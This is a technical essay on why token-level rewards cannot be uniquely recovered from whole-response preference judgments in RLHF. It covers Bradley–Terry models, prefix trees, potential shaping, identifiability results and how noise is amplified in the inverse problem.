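# Recovering token-level rewards from judgments of whole responses: an ill-posed inverse problem

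## Whole-response judgments, token rewards and inverse problems

A language model writes a response one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of a word), but the people who train it usually judge the response as a whole. Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg. One response reads "Eight minutes for a firm yolk, then cool it in cold water." Another reads "Great question! Most cooks boil an egg for about eight minutes." A rater picks the first. Perhaps the rater liked the extra tip or the mention of the yolk, or disliked the flattery in the second. The recorded choice is the same in every case, so we can't tell from it which words led to the preference or how much each contributed.

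Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which parts of a response caused its good or bad result. Several training methods need a numerical reward for each token. Working back from a response's total reward to the rewards of its tokens is an inverse problem, as is reconstructing an image of a slice of the body from X-rays.

### From preferences to a score

The judgments usually enter training through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version OpenAI used for its InstructGPT models. About 40 contractors wrote sample answers and ranked the model's responses, between four and nine at a time; a ranking of nine gives 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then trained a reward model, a second neural network that takes a prompt with a complete response and returns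 a single number. Reinforcement learning adjusted the language model to produce responses that receive high numbers.

The Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952, connects those numbers to choices. If two responses to one prompt have total scores R₁ and R₂, the chance that a judge prefers response 1 is

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50 percent chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response about a 73 percent chance, and a lead of 2 about 88 percent. Fitting a reward model means searching for scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

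Only the difference between scores appears in the formula. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) therefore explain in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt to the scores of all its responses changes no preference probability. It also doesn't change the best policy, the model's rule for choosing the next token, under the usual training objective, so this ambiguity is harmless. Ouyang and colleagues resolve it by shifting the scores so that the sample answers the contractors wrote have an average score of zero.

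Judgments are also noisy. The InstructGPT labelers agreed with one another 72.6 percent of the time. If every pair had the same gap in score, and labelers chose independently by the Bradley–Terry formula, that rate would mean each labeler picks the better response about 84 percent of the time, which corresponds to a gap of roughly 1.6. Some errors do not become rarer as the gap grows. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, assumed that a person answers at random in one comparison out of ten, however large the gap, so no preference probability in their model can exceed 95 percent.

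Christiano's team compared clips of simulated robots and Atari games, each one to two seconds long, and treated a clip's score as the sum of unseen rewards, one for each moment. Applied to text, the same assumption makes a response's score the sum of its token rewards.

### Why trainers want a reward for each token

When each response gets a single score, the simplest training rules give every token the same weight. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) derives this for REINFORCE, the basic algorithm of this kind, whose update multiplies the gradient of each token's log-probability by the reward of the whole response. The update therefore penalizes a good sentence in a bad answer as much as the mistake that spoiled it. Averaging over enough responses separates the good tokens from the bad ones, but slowly and with high variance.

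Longer responses make this worse. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of 69 papers on credit assignment for language models, reports that a typical response to an easy mathematics problem is about 500 tokens long, while the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages around 23,000 tokens on problems from the AIME competition. Models that act as agents, calling tools and reading the results, produce even longer responses. In one software-engineering set-up, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per run, and each run was judged only as a success or failure. If a run fails, a wrong tool call on the third turn receives the same penalty as each of the dozens of sensible actions after it.

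Standard RLHF already assigns token rewards, in a sense. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) points out that it applies the reward model's score at the final, end-of-response token. (Each token also carries a small penalty for drifting from the starting model.) These rewards add up to the right total for every response, but nobody takes them to mean that the final token alone determined the response's quality. *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (Zhang, 2025) treats the late arrival of the score as the main reason to look for denser rewards.

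Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *S2T-RLHF*, call deriving token rewards directly from a response's score "ill-posed". They argue that people judge claims, refusals and tone, which are expressed in sentences, and that a single token often has no meaning a rater could have weighed. Splitting a noisy score more finely than the judgment itself can then amplify the noise and make training less stable. Their method first divides the score among sentences, then makes only bounded adjustments within each one. The objection conflates two claims that rest on different evidence: that token rewards are hard to recover, and that they may not exist.

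### The prefix tree

Writing the problem as equations makes both claims easier to examine. Rafailov and colleagues (2024) set out the usual formulation, in which a state is the prompt plus every token so far and an action appends one token. Each action leads to exactly one next state, and two texts that have diverged never become the same again, so the states form a tree. Its root is the prompt, each node is a partial response (a prefix), and each edge adds one token. A complete response is a path from the root to a leaf.

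A token reward belongs to an edge, which means to a token in its context: "not" after "do" and "not" after "why" have separate rewards. The return of a response is the sum along its path,

R = r(s₁, w₁) + r(s₂, w₂) + … + r(s_T, w_T),

where w_t is the token at position t, s_t the prefix before it, and T the length. Now list all the unknown token rewards in a column r and all the measured returns in a column y. Let A be a table with a row for each response and a column for each edge, holding 1 where the response uses the edge and 0 elsewhere. Then

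y = Ar + noise.

These tables get large quickly. With a vocabulary of two tokens and responses ten tokens long, there are 1,024 responses and 2,046 edges. Real vocabularies have tens of thousands of tokens, so any set of judgments covers only a tiny fraction of the tree.

Scores fit this equation directly. Preferences need one more step, because a comparison takes the difference between two entries of Ar, passes it through the logistic function and records only a yes or no. If many judges compare the same pair, the share who choose each response gives an estimate of the difference in returns. Unlimited comparisons therefore carry the same information as scores, except that they don't determine the constant for each prompt.

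The tree describes a model that writes left to right without interruption. Diffusion language models need a different description because they fill in masked positions over several rounds; *DTCA* (2026) proposes a way to assign token credit for them. Agents are harder because the text may not record the state of a tool or web page. Zhang's survey constructs two hypothetical worlds that produce identical logs of text, actions and rewards, but the action helps in one and hurts in the other, so no analysis of the logs could determine even whether the credit is positive or negative.

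### What makes an inverse problem ill-posed

The forward map is the rule that turns token rewards into the judgments they would produce. For the tree, it is addition. *Introduction to Regularization and Learning Methods for Inverse Problems* (Bednarski and Roith, 2025) gives computed tomography as a standard example of the same structure. An X-ray loses intensity along a line through the body, each measurement records the total loss, and the scanner's software must calculate how much was lost at each point.

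X-ray lines cross at different angles, so each point of the body lies on many lines, each passing through a different set of other points. These crossings help distinguish neighboring tissues in a scan. The analogy is limited because a prefix tree has no such crossings, since every response that reaches a given token has passed through exactly the same tokens before it.

Recovering token-level rewards from judgments of whole responses is an inverse problem. In 1902 the French mathematician Jacques Hadamard gave three conditions for a problem to be well-posed, and a problem that fails any of them is ill-posed.

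**Existence** requires that every possible set of data have a solution. Exact scores on a tree always have one, because each score can be assigned to the last edge of its path. Comparisons may have none. For example, if most raters prefer X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, no three returns can reproduce all three majorities.

**Uniqueness** requires that there be only one solution. *Data-driven approaches to inverse problems* (Schönlieb and Shumaylov, 2025) gives the counterexample of a system with more unknowns than equations, which may have infinitely many solutions. A complete prefix tree gives such a system when responses are longer than one token.

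**Stability** means that a small change in the data produces only a small change in the solution. Bednarski and Roith show how this fails when someone tries to recover a signal from its running totals. The forward map adds up the signal, and the inverse takes differences between the totals over tiny steps. A ripple in the totals with height 0.01 and 100 cycles is too small to see on a graph, but it becomes an error of height about 6 in the recovered signal.

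The null space of A is the set of changes to the token rewards r that A maps to zero. If one set of token rewards fits the judgments, adding anything from the null space gives another set that fits equally well. *Toward Well-Posed Problems in the Social Sciences* (2026) calls this observational equivalence, meaning that infinitely many parameter settings produce the same data. Reinforcement-learning theorists call one family of these null-space changes potential shaping.

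Singular values measure how strongly the data respond to inputs outside the null space. Any matrix splits its input into independent patterns and multiplies each by a factor, its singular value. The standard inverse, given in *Data-driven Regularization for Inverse Problems* (2026), divides by the same factors. A pattern with a singular value of 0.01 appears in the data at a hundredth of its original size, so the inverse must multiply it by 100, along with the noise in it. A pattern with a singular value of zero is in the null space and doesn't appear in the data at all. The condition number is the ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest. When it is very large, noise can make a problem impossible to solve accurately in practice, even if the problem has exactly one solution.

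The usual remedy is regularization, which adds an assumption or a penalty that selects one stable solution among those the data allow, for instance the one with the smallest rewards. *What Inverse Problems Can Be Solved Using Neural Networks?* (2026) equates solving an ill-posed problem with specifying and applying a regularization algorithm, and cites a proof that no method can solve such a problem without explicitly using the size of the noise. Two teams with identical judgments but different assumptions can therefore report different token rewards, and both sets may fit the judgments perfectly. The noise in these judgments includes disagreement between labelers, so the disagreement rate becomes an input to the calculation, though many training reports treat it as a note on data quality.

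### An example with two tokens

A small tree shows most of these difficulties. The vocabulary has two tokens, a and b, and every response has length two. Response aa has return 1, and ab, ba and bb have return 0. For example, each response could be a two-step proof, where a is a correct step and b is a mistake, and the grader gives a point only if both steps are correct. The table shows the matrix A, with the returns in the last column.

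| Response | a first | b first | a after a | b after a | a after b | b after b | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ab | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ba | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| bb | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each row is an equation. In the top row, the reward for opening with a plus the reward for a second a after it equals 1. There are four returns and six unknown token rewards. A judge who followed the Bradley–Terry formula would choose aa over any other response about 73 percent of the time and would choose evenly between any two of the others. This leaves open how to divide the single point between the two correct steps and how much to penalize the mistakes.

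### Three meanings of a correct token reward

Suppose a method returns six numbers for this tree. Whether they are correct depends on what its designers wanted them to measure, and papers on token credit often conflate three different targets.

One is the judge's true local reward. A grader who gives marks step by step and adds them up has such rewards, and they don't depend on which model wrote the response. A reader who forms an overall impression may have none, which is the more fundamental part of the objection from Chen and colleagues. The clean test is to generate judgments from known token rewards, run the method on those judgments, and compare the rewards it recovers with the known ones. Christiano and colleagues used artificial judges of this kind, whose choices followed the task's real reward, but they measured how well the trained agent performed and did not score the recovered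 rewards one by one.

Another target is the advantage of a token, which is how much taking it changes the expected final result compared with the policy's average choice at that point. The advantage depends on the policy. In the two-token example, a policy that picks a or b with equal chance succeeds a quarter of the time overall and half the time after opening with a, so the opening a has an advantage of 0.25. For a policy that picks a nine times out of ten, the success rates are 0.81 and 0.9, so the advantage of the same token under the same judge falls to 0.09.

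An experimenter can test a token's claimed advantage by returning to the prefix, continuing many times with the token and many times with alternatives, and comparing the average results. Zhang's survey shows that the comparison is unbiased if both branches start from the same restored state and follow the same declared procedure. Changing the set of alternatives or the policy for finishing the response changes the quantity being measured, so a number labeled "credit" means little unless both choices are stated.

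Rewards and advantages are easy to confuse because both can fit the same data. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) compares two accounts of how people choose. People may respond to the total reward in what they see, or to regret, meaning how far each decision fell short of the best available. Both accounts predict the same preferences between two complete responses to the same prompt. The fitted numbers may therefore be rewards or optimal advantages (advantages measured against the best possible policy), and more comparisons of this kind cannot show which.

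The remaining target is any signal that makes training work, whether or not it is faithful to the judge. The test is to train one model with the signal and another without it, using equal resources, and have fresh judges compare their responses. In some of the tasks that Christiano and colleagues tried, agents trained on human comparisons did better than agents trained on the task's real reward, possibly because the learned reward gave more guidance along the way. Knox and colleagues prove that a trainer who mistakes exact optimal advantages for rewards and optimizes them still arrives at the same set of optimal policies. A successful training run is therefore weak evidence that anyone has recovered the judge's token rewards.

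## Proofs of what unlimited judgments can determine

Even in the best possible case, judgments of whole responses don't determine the token rewards. In that case, the judge has a reward in mind for every token and adds them up, and we have unlimited judgments of every possible response to a prompt, so noise averages out completely. The proof uses only a count and a few lines of algebra, and it also shows which questions about token credit can be answered.

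### Counting the unknowns

A vocabulary of V tokens allows V first tokens, V² two-token prefixes and so on. A tree of responses T tokens long therefore has

V + V² + … + V^T

edges, each with an unknown reward, but only V^T complete responses and so V^T returns. For V = 2 and T = 3 that makes 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 unknowns and 8 equations. The equations are independent, because every response ends on an edge that no other response uses. The null space therefore has 14 − 8 = 6 dimensions, which means that six numbers can vary freely without changing a single return. Comparisons add a seventh, since they don't reveal a constant added to all eight returns.

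In general the null space has V + … + V^(T−1) dimensions, one for each prefix that is neither empty nor complete. This is only about 1/V of the number of unknowns, a tiny fraction for a vocabulary of 50,000, but it understates the ambiguity because nearly all the edges of a large tree are at its last level. Any single response has T rewards and one return, so the first T − 1 rewards can take any values and the last one makes up the difference.

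### Why the null space is potential shaping

Consider any change d to the token rewards that leaves every return as it was, so that d adds up to zero along every complete response. For each prefix s, let Φ(s) be the sum of the changes from the root to s. Φ is zero at the root, where the sum has no terms, and zero at every leaf, by assumption. If sw is the prefix s followed by the token w, the change on the edge between them is

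d(s, w) = Φ(sw) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Conversely, adding these differences to the rewards for any Φ that is zero at the root and the leaves does not change any return, because each intermediate value of Φ along a response is added once and subtracted once. The null space of the returns is therefore exactly potential shaping with zero potential at the root and the leaves. When V = 2 and T = 3, the values of Φ at the six intermediate prefixes account for all six dimensions. With comparisons, the leaves may share any common value, which gives the seventh. The argument also holds for responses of different lengths.

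In the earlier example of a two-step proof, only the response aa earns a point. The proof has two intermediate prefixes, and the table varies Φ at one of them, the prefix a.

| Token reward | Φ(a) = 0 | Φ(a) = 1 | Φ(a) = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a first | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| b first | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a after a | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| b after a | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| a after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| b after b | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three columns give aa a return of 1 and the other responses 0. The first rewards finishing the proof. The second rewards a correct opening and subtracts that reward if a mistake follows. The third subtracts a point for a correct opening and adds one for a mistake after it. This is absurd, but no amount of grading whole proofs would rule it out.

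When responses are longer than one token, every edge touches at least one intermediate prefix, so no individual token reward is identifiable. Some combinations of rewards are identifiable, such as the difference between the rewards of two alternative last tokens after the same prefix. For example, the reward for "a after a" is 1 higher than the reward for "b after a" in every column.

Once the policy is specified, unlimited judgments can in principle determine the advantage of every token, even though they cannot determine the judge's local rewards. The expected return after a prefix is a weighted average of complete returns, which unlimited scores determine. Comparisons also suffice, because the constant they leave unknown cancels in the advantage. For a policy that picks a or b with equal chance, the opening a has an advantage of 0.25 in all three columns. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation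 and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) proves the general statement. Shaping lowers the expected return from a prefix and the value of each possible next token by the same amount, Φ, so the difference between them does not change.

### Scores for unfinished responses

Some systems need a score before the response is complete. Reward-guided decoding, for example, steers a language model without changing its weights. At each step, it takes the most likely next tokens, uses a reward model to score the text so far with each one added, and adds a multiple of that score to the token's log-probability.

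Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, show that a reward model trained only on complete responses may give an unfinished one any score. They prove this by counting equations and unknowns. The result also follows from the null space, because a prefix's score is the sum of its rewards so far, and shaping changes that sum by Φ(s). In their example, the last token gets the whole reward and the others get zero. Such a model fits every comparison perfectly, but a decoder using it would get no guidance until the final token.

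A real network may not behave this badly, so it is worth measuring. Rashid and colleagues took 40 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, cut some pairs to a quarter, half or three quarters of their length, and asked two people which summary in each pair looked more promising. A reward model trained on full summaries matched their choices on 50, 43 and 50 percent of the pairs at those lengths, and on 80 percent of the uncut pairs. These figures are rough because there were only about ten pairs per length before ties were removed.

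Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, found the same pattern at a larger scale. Across seven base models, standard reward models identified the preferred response 84 to 94 percent of the time from the full text, but only 48 to 60 percent from the first half. The first half usually does contain enough information to identify the preferred response. When two terms were added to the training objective, the largest model's accuracy from the first half rose from 60.1 to 88.9 percent, while its accuracy on full responses barely changed.

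Those extra terms push each prefix's score toward the expected final score given the text so far. This target has one correct value for a given policy, but the value changes if a different policy continues the text. Nikulkov notes that it measures the expected outcome and "not intrinsic prefix quality".

As a remedy, Rashid and colleagues propose training on prefixes directly. They assume that if one response beat another, its first i tokens also beat the other's first i tokens, for every i. *TokenRatio* (2026) applies the same idea to single tokens. At each position, it treats the winner's next token as preferred to the loser's, although the two tokens follow different texts.

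According to Rashid and colleagues, with unlimited data the difference between two prefix scores gives the chance that a response starting with one prefix beats a response starting with the other. But each prefix inherits its label from the whole response, and that label can be wrong about the prefix itself, as when a response opens with an error and wins on its later paragraphs. Averaging corrects this only if the same prefix appears in many comparisons, and beyond the first few tokens of a long response, almost every prefix appears only once.

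The proof also assumes that a flexible enough model can match these winning chances exactly, but Bradley–Terry scores can't always do so. Suppose three prefixes each lead to three equally likely completions, with qualities {2, 4, 9}, {1, 6, 8} and {3, 5, 7}, and that the judge nearly always picks the better completion. The first prefix then beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each in 5 of 9 pairings, and no three scores can reproduce that cycle.

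Finally, the decoder doesn't reproduce the policy that ordinary RLHF targets. Rashid and colleagues show that the decoder's next-token probabilities are proportional to the ratio of two RLHF policies for different prefix lengths. Computing the ordinary RLHF policy's exact next-token probabilities would require summing over all possible continuations, whose number grows exponentially with length.

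Prefix training helped the decoder. On summaries, the decoder reached an average reward of 2.36, compared with 1.57 for guidance by a full-response reward model and 2.41 for reinforcement learning with the standard PPO algorithm. On dialogue, the gain over full-response guidance was 0.09, about half a standard error. These results measure the quality of the generated text, so they don't show whether the prefix scores match anything in the judge's own evaluation.

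### What rankings, noisy choices and fragments reveal

Skalse and colleagues worked out what each of several forms of unlimited data can't determine about the rewards. In their theorems, a trajectory is a complete run from a starting state, and a fragment is any stretch of a trajectory, including a single step or no steps. The theorems assume an infinite horizon and a discount factor strictly below 1, while the direct proof above covers finite, undiscounted responses. The table omits rewards for steps that can't occur, which no data of this kind can determine.

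| Unlimited data | What stays undetermined |
|---|---|
| Exact returns of trajectories (Theorem 3.7) | Shaping with zero potential at every start |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments (3.8) | Nothing |
| Noisy comparisons of trajectories (3.9) | Shaping with one common potential at every start |
| Noiseless ranking of fragments (3.10) | At least the scale; at most any order-preserving change that keeps zero at zero |
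| Noiseless ranking of trajectories (3.11) | At least the scale and shaping with one common potential at every start |
| Ranking of lotteries over trajectories (3.12) | The scale and shaping with one common potential at every start |

The common potential requires that judges also compare responses to different prompts. Language-model raters usually don't, so each prompt has its own constant.

Judgments of fragments can determine so much because a fragment can be as short as one token. If a judge prefers a single token to an empty fragment 73 percent of the time, the Bradley–Terry formula gives that token a reward of 1, which doesn't have to be divided among several tokens.

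Noisy choices reveal more about returns than perfect ones. A perfect judge always picks the response with the higher return, whether the gap is 0.1 or 10, so its choices reveal only how the responses rank. A noisy judge makes more mistakes when the gap is small, so its mistake rate measures the gap. If the judge prefers response 1 to response 2 with probability p, the return of response 1 minus that of response 2 is log(p / (1 − p)).

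That calculation requires knowing the exact form of the noise. Suppose one response wins 90 percent of the time. Under the plain Bradley–Terry model, the gap is 2.20. If the judge also answers at random in one comparison out of ten, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, the same 90 percent implies a gap of 2.83. More data will make the 90 percent estimate more precise but won't show which gap is right. Skalse and colleagues say that their result relies on the precise form of the noise.

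A ranking omits the sizes of the gaps between rewards, and those sizes can change which decision is best. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) describes a choice between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of winning and losing, where a loss is worth −10. A perfect ranking is the same whether a win is worth 9 or 11, with winning first, the safe option second and losing last, but the gamble is worth taking only if a win is worth more than 10. A language model faces this choice when it can either decline to give a figure or attempt a calculation it gets right half the time. Asking the judge to rank lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, recovers the relative sizes of the gaps.

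### When judges don't add up rewards

The perfect score for fragments depends on people judging a fragment by the rewards inside it. Knox and colleagues doubt that they do. In one of their examples, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but ends before the crash, and another shows a car scraping the wall and escaping. The first clip contains more reward because it includes no crash, but most people would presumably prefer the second. Regret matches that preference, because the first driver has chosen badly and the second well. In a delivery game played on a grid, regret also predicted the choices of people recruited online better than summed reward did.

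The regret of a complete response is the best return available from its prompt minus the response's own return. When two complete responses to the same prompt are compared, the best available return is the same for both and cancels, so the two accounts agree. This cancellation does not occur for fragments that start or end at different prefixes.

Shaping doesn't change advantages, so it doesn't change regret either. If the judge goes by regret, even unlimited comparisons of fragments contain no information about Φ and add nothing to whole-response judgments, although the same comparisons determine every token reward for another kind of judge. Knox and colleagues prove that regret-based preferences are identifiable, but their definition requires only that the recovered reward have the same optimal policies as the true one.

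A reader might also judge an unfinished text by how it will probably turn out. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models this judgment as the reward so far plus the future reward the judge expects, called the bootstrapped return. For example, a chess player who likes a position where the opponent has lost a queen likes it mostly because they expect to win from it. Under this model, comparing prefixes of responses to one prompt determines only the sum. Moving credit between the reward so far and the expected future reward, which is again potential shaping, doesn't change any choice.

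Marklund and Van Roy prove that, under their axioms, fitting both parts together recovers a reward that ranks long-run outcomes correctly, even if the judge's expectations are mistaken. A regret model needs those expectations to be right. Fitting summed reward to choices of this kind doesn't generally give a reward aligned with the judge's goals. Rashid and colleagues had people compare cut-off summaries and say which looked the most promising to complete. Those judgments are about expected results, so summed reward is the wrong model for them.

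Researchers can influence which rule people follow. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) showed people the relevant calculations, trained them in a rule, or changed only the wording of the question. The first two methods brought choices close to either target rule. Rewording worked for some rules in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new task, they failed to follow one of the rules at all. The researchers used sequential decision tasks. They did not test whether similar instructions would make readers of half-finished text count only the reward so far, and I would not assume it.

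### Assumptions that restore a unique answer

The usual solution is to describe each token w in its context s by a list of features φ(s, w) and assume that its reward is a weighted sum of them, θ · φ(s, w), with the same weights θ in every context. The return is then the dot product of θ and the features summed over the response. The weights are unique if the table of summed features, with a row for each response, has full column rank, meaning that no nonzero choice of weights gives zero in every row. With comparisons, the same condition applies to the differences between rows.

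The simplest version gives each vocabulary item the same reward wherever it appears. The two-step proof then has only two unknowns, and the scores for aa and bb determine that a is worth 0.5 and b is worth 0. But ab should then score 0.5, and its actual score is 0. The assumption rules out multiple solutions, but here it also leaves no exact solution. The least-squares fit gives a reward of 0.375 to a and −0.125 to b, and predicts 0.75 for the correct proof and 0.25 for a proof with one mistake. In language, this assumption requires "not" to be worth the same in "do not" and "why not".

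Under a looser assumption, the rewards may again not be unique. Suppose each token has a separate reward for each position. Adding 1 to every first-position reward and subtracting 1 from every second-position reward then leaves all returns unchanged, so a trainer has to check the rank, not just count parameters. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) studies shared features when the data are demonstrations instead of judgments. There, the curvature of the training loss shows which combinations of weights the data determine, and directions in which the loss is flat remain undetermined.

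If all the compared texts have the same length, adding a constant to every token reward changes no preference. Knox and colleagues show that such a constant can matter a great deal in a task that ends when the agent reaches a goal. The agent hurries to the goal if the reward is −1 per step, but avoids it forever if the reward is +1. For a language model, the constant determines whether extra words increase the total reward. Comparisons between responses of different lengths can determine the constant.

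Neural reward models also share parameters across contexts, but their features aren't specified in advance. *ResponseRank* (2025) describes what carries over from the classical theory, in which Bradley–Terry scores for a fixed set of items are unique up to a constant if chains of wins connect every item to every other in both directions. In RLHF, each response usually appears only once, so features that responses share have to provide the connections. A network will still output a token reward for a context unlike any in its comparisons, but its architecture and training procedure determine that value when the comparisons don't.

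Data from several environments can also help. Skalse and colleagues prove that two data sources with different kinds of ambiguity rule out more rewards together than either does alone. They add that most sources from a single environment have similar ambiguities. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) cite work by Cao and colleagues that narrowed the possible rewards by observing behavior in more than one environment.

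This is harder to arrange for plain text, because appending a token always has the same effect. A new prompt starts a new tree that shares no prefix with the old one, so it helps only if the trainer also makes the shared-reward assumption that some rewards carry over. This is easier with agents, because an experimenter could keep an action's reward fixed and change what the tool returns afterward, provided the judge values the action the same way in both cases.

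Comparing fragments instead requires assuming that a reader can value a clause, or even a single token, apart from what follows it. Chen and colleagues' objection to judging single tokens applies fully here. Comparing fragments long enough to judge doesn't separate the rewards of the tokens inside them, so sentence-level comparisons would at best determine sentence-level rewards.

### When the ambiguity matters

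Under Skalse and colleagues' general test, a data source is good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result for that purpose. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) takes the same approach to comparisons with four possible answers. It first finds the rewards that produce identical comparisons, then examines what can still be guaranteed.

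Shaping can't alter the ranking of policies by expected return, because it leaves every return unchanged or shifts all of them by the same constant. But training also depends on the individual updates. Policy-gradient methods, such as REINFORCE, differ in how they use the token rewards to compute each token's weight in the update. The table shows what shaping adds to the weight of the token w_t, where s_t is the prefix before the token and s_{t+1} includes it. The last row gives the change in a guided decoder's score for the same token.

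| How the method uses token rewards | What shaping adds |
|---|---|
| All rewards from w_t to the end, undiscounted | −Φ(s_t) |
| The same rewards with discount factor γ | −Φ(s_t) + (1 − γ)[Φ(s_{t+1}) + γΦ(s_{t+2}) + …] |
| Only the next n rewards | Φ(s_{t+n}) − Φ(s_t) |
| Only the token's own reward | Φ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t) |
| The prefix score in guided decoding | Φ(s_{t+1}) |

A term that depends only on s_t is the same for every possible next token, so it acts as a baseline, a number subtracted from every alternative. It drops out of the average update because the probabilities of the alternatives sum to 1. Every row except the first contains a value of Φ that depends on the chosen token, and that value can change the direction of training.

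Even in the harmless case, Φ can make the updates much noisier. Suppose the model has written a correct first step and now chooses a or b with equal chance. With Φ(a) = 0, choosing a moves a's logit (the number that sets its probability) by +0.5 and choosing b leaves it unchanged, so the average update is 0.25. With Φ(a) = 100, the two updates are −49.5 and +50. Their average is still 0.25, but a trainer would need an enormous number of samples to detect it.

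**Discounting** makes a response's value depend on when its rewards arrive, which whole-response judgments don't determine. Take two responses of two tokens each. One has a return of 1, all on its second token, and the other has a return of 0.9, all on its first. With a discount factor of 0.8, their values at the start are 0.8 and 0.9, so training favors the worse response. Another way of dividing the same returns between the tokens would favor the better one.

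The effect grows with response length. When the reward comes at the end and the value estimate is weak, Chen and colleagues approximate the advantage of token t as γ^(T−t) times the final reward. For a response of 500 tokens and a discount factor of 0.99, the first token's advantage is about 0.7 percent of the final reward. It would be about 20 percent if the same return were spread evenly over the tokens. Knox and colleagues add that when the data treat a whole response as a single action, preferences based on summed reward contain no information about the discount factor.

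**Truncated advantage estimates** add up the next few rewards and estimate the rest with a learned value function. Once the value function has adjusted fully to the shaped rewards, it equals the original value function minus Φ, and the terms that shaping added cancel. Until then, part of Φ remains in the updates.

When training uses **each token's own reward alone**, later rewards cannot compensate for earlier ones. In the two-step proof, all three columns fit the grader's scores exactly, but the one with Φ(a) = 1 encourages the correct opening, the one with Φ(a) = 0 gives it no signal, and the one with Φ(a) = −1 discourages it.

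**Guided decoding** fails in the same way. In the column with Φ(a) = −1, the prefix a scores −1 and the prefix b scores 0, so the decoder is more likely to choose b, and no proof that starts with b can earn the point.

Some choices of Φ avoid these failures. Suppose the original reward all comes at the end and Φ(s) is the best return reachable from s, up to a constant for the prompt. The shaped rewards are then the optimal advantages, so the best token at every prefix has a reward of 0 and every other token has a negative one. Knox and colleagues later showed that discounting such rewards doesn't change the optimal policies, and that picking the token with the highest immediate reward is optimal. In the two-step proof, these rewards are 0 for opening with a, −1 for opening with b, −1 for a mistake after a, and 0 for everything else.

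Unlimited judgments would determine these numbers, but only by covering every continuation of every prefix. A model trained on a finite sample has to estimate them. Knox and colleagues found that the danger in general tasks comes from loops, which let an agent keep collecting a mistaken reward. A prefix tree has no loops, but small errors can still add up over a long response. An error of +0.01 per token adds 5 points over 500 tokens, about three times the gap of 1.6 implied by the InstructGPT labelers' rate of agreement.

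## Calculations of how noise grows in recovered rewards

If some rewards are shared across contexts and the table of summed features has full column rank, the judgments determine a unique set of token-level rewards. But if the table is close to losing full rank, ordinary disagreement among raters can make the recovered rewards mostly noise.

Sharing rewards causes this problem. On the bare tree, each response ends on its own edge, so AAᵀ is the identity matrix plus a matrix with no negative eigenvalues, and every nonzero singular value of A is at least 1. (For the two-step proof, they are √3 and 1, each occurring twice.) The smallest-norm solution therefore never magnifies the noise in the scores, and all the ambiguity is in the null space. Sharing leaves far fewer unknowns, but some reward patterns that had no effect on the scores now have a small one, so recovering them magnifies the noise.

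### Dividing by the singular values

Let X be the table of summed features, with a row for each judgment. The row for a comparison holds the difference between the two responses. The singular value decomposition writes X as

X = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …

Each vᵢ is a pattern of feature weights, and uᵢ is the pattern of judgments it produces. The v's are perpendicular and have length 1, and so are the u's. If the true weights are θ and the data are y = Xθ + e, where e is the noise, the least-squares estimate is

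θ̂ = Σ (uᵢᵀy / σᵢ) vᵢ = θ + Σ (uᵢᵀe / σᵢ) vᵢ.

When each judgment has independent noise with variance s², every uᵢᵀe also has variance s². The error along pattern i then has variance s²/σᵢ².

Hansen's *Lectures on Linear Inverse Problems* gives a small system that we can read as three scored responses and two token features. The feature matrix X has rows (0.16, 0.10), (0.17, 0.11) and (2.02, 1.29), the true weights are (1, 1), and the scores are off by 0.01, −0.03 and 0.02. Least squares returns (7.01, −8.40). The singular values of X are about 2.4 and 0.0022, so inverting X multiplies noise along the second singular direction by about 450. The weights (1.65, 0) and (0, 2.58) are also wrong, but both they and the least-squares solution fit the noisy scores better than the true weights do.

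Noise does less damage when the true weights θ have only small components along the patterns that barely affect the data. The discrete Picard condition formalizes this by requiring the noise-free coefficients |uᵢᵀXθ| to shrink, on average, faster than the singular values σᵢ. Each coefficient equals σᵢ|vᵢᵀθ|, so the components |vᵢᵀθ| must also shrink, on average, as the patterns get weaker.

Independent noise adds about the same amount to every coefficient, as *Approximation Accuracy of the Krylov Subspaces for Linear Discrete Ill-Posed Problems* (2018) explains. The measured coefficients first fall with the signal, then level off at the size of the noise. Beyond that point, the inverse mostly divides noise by smaller and smaller numbers.

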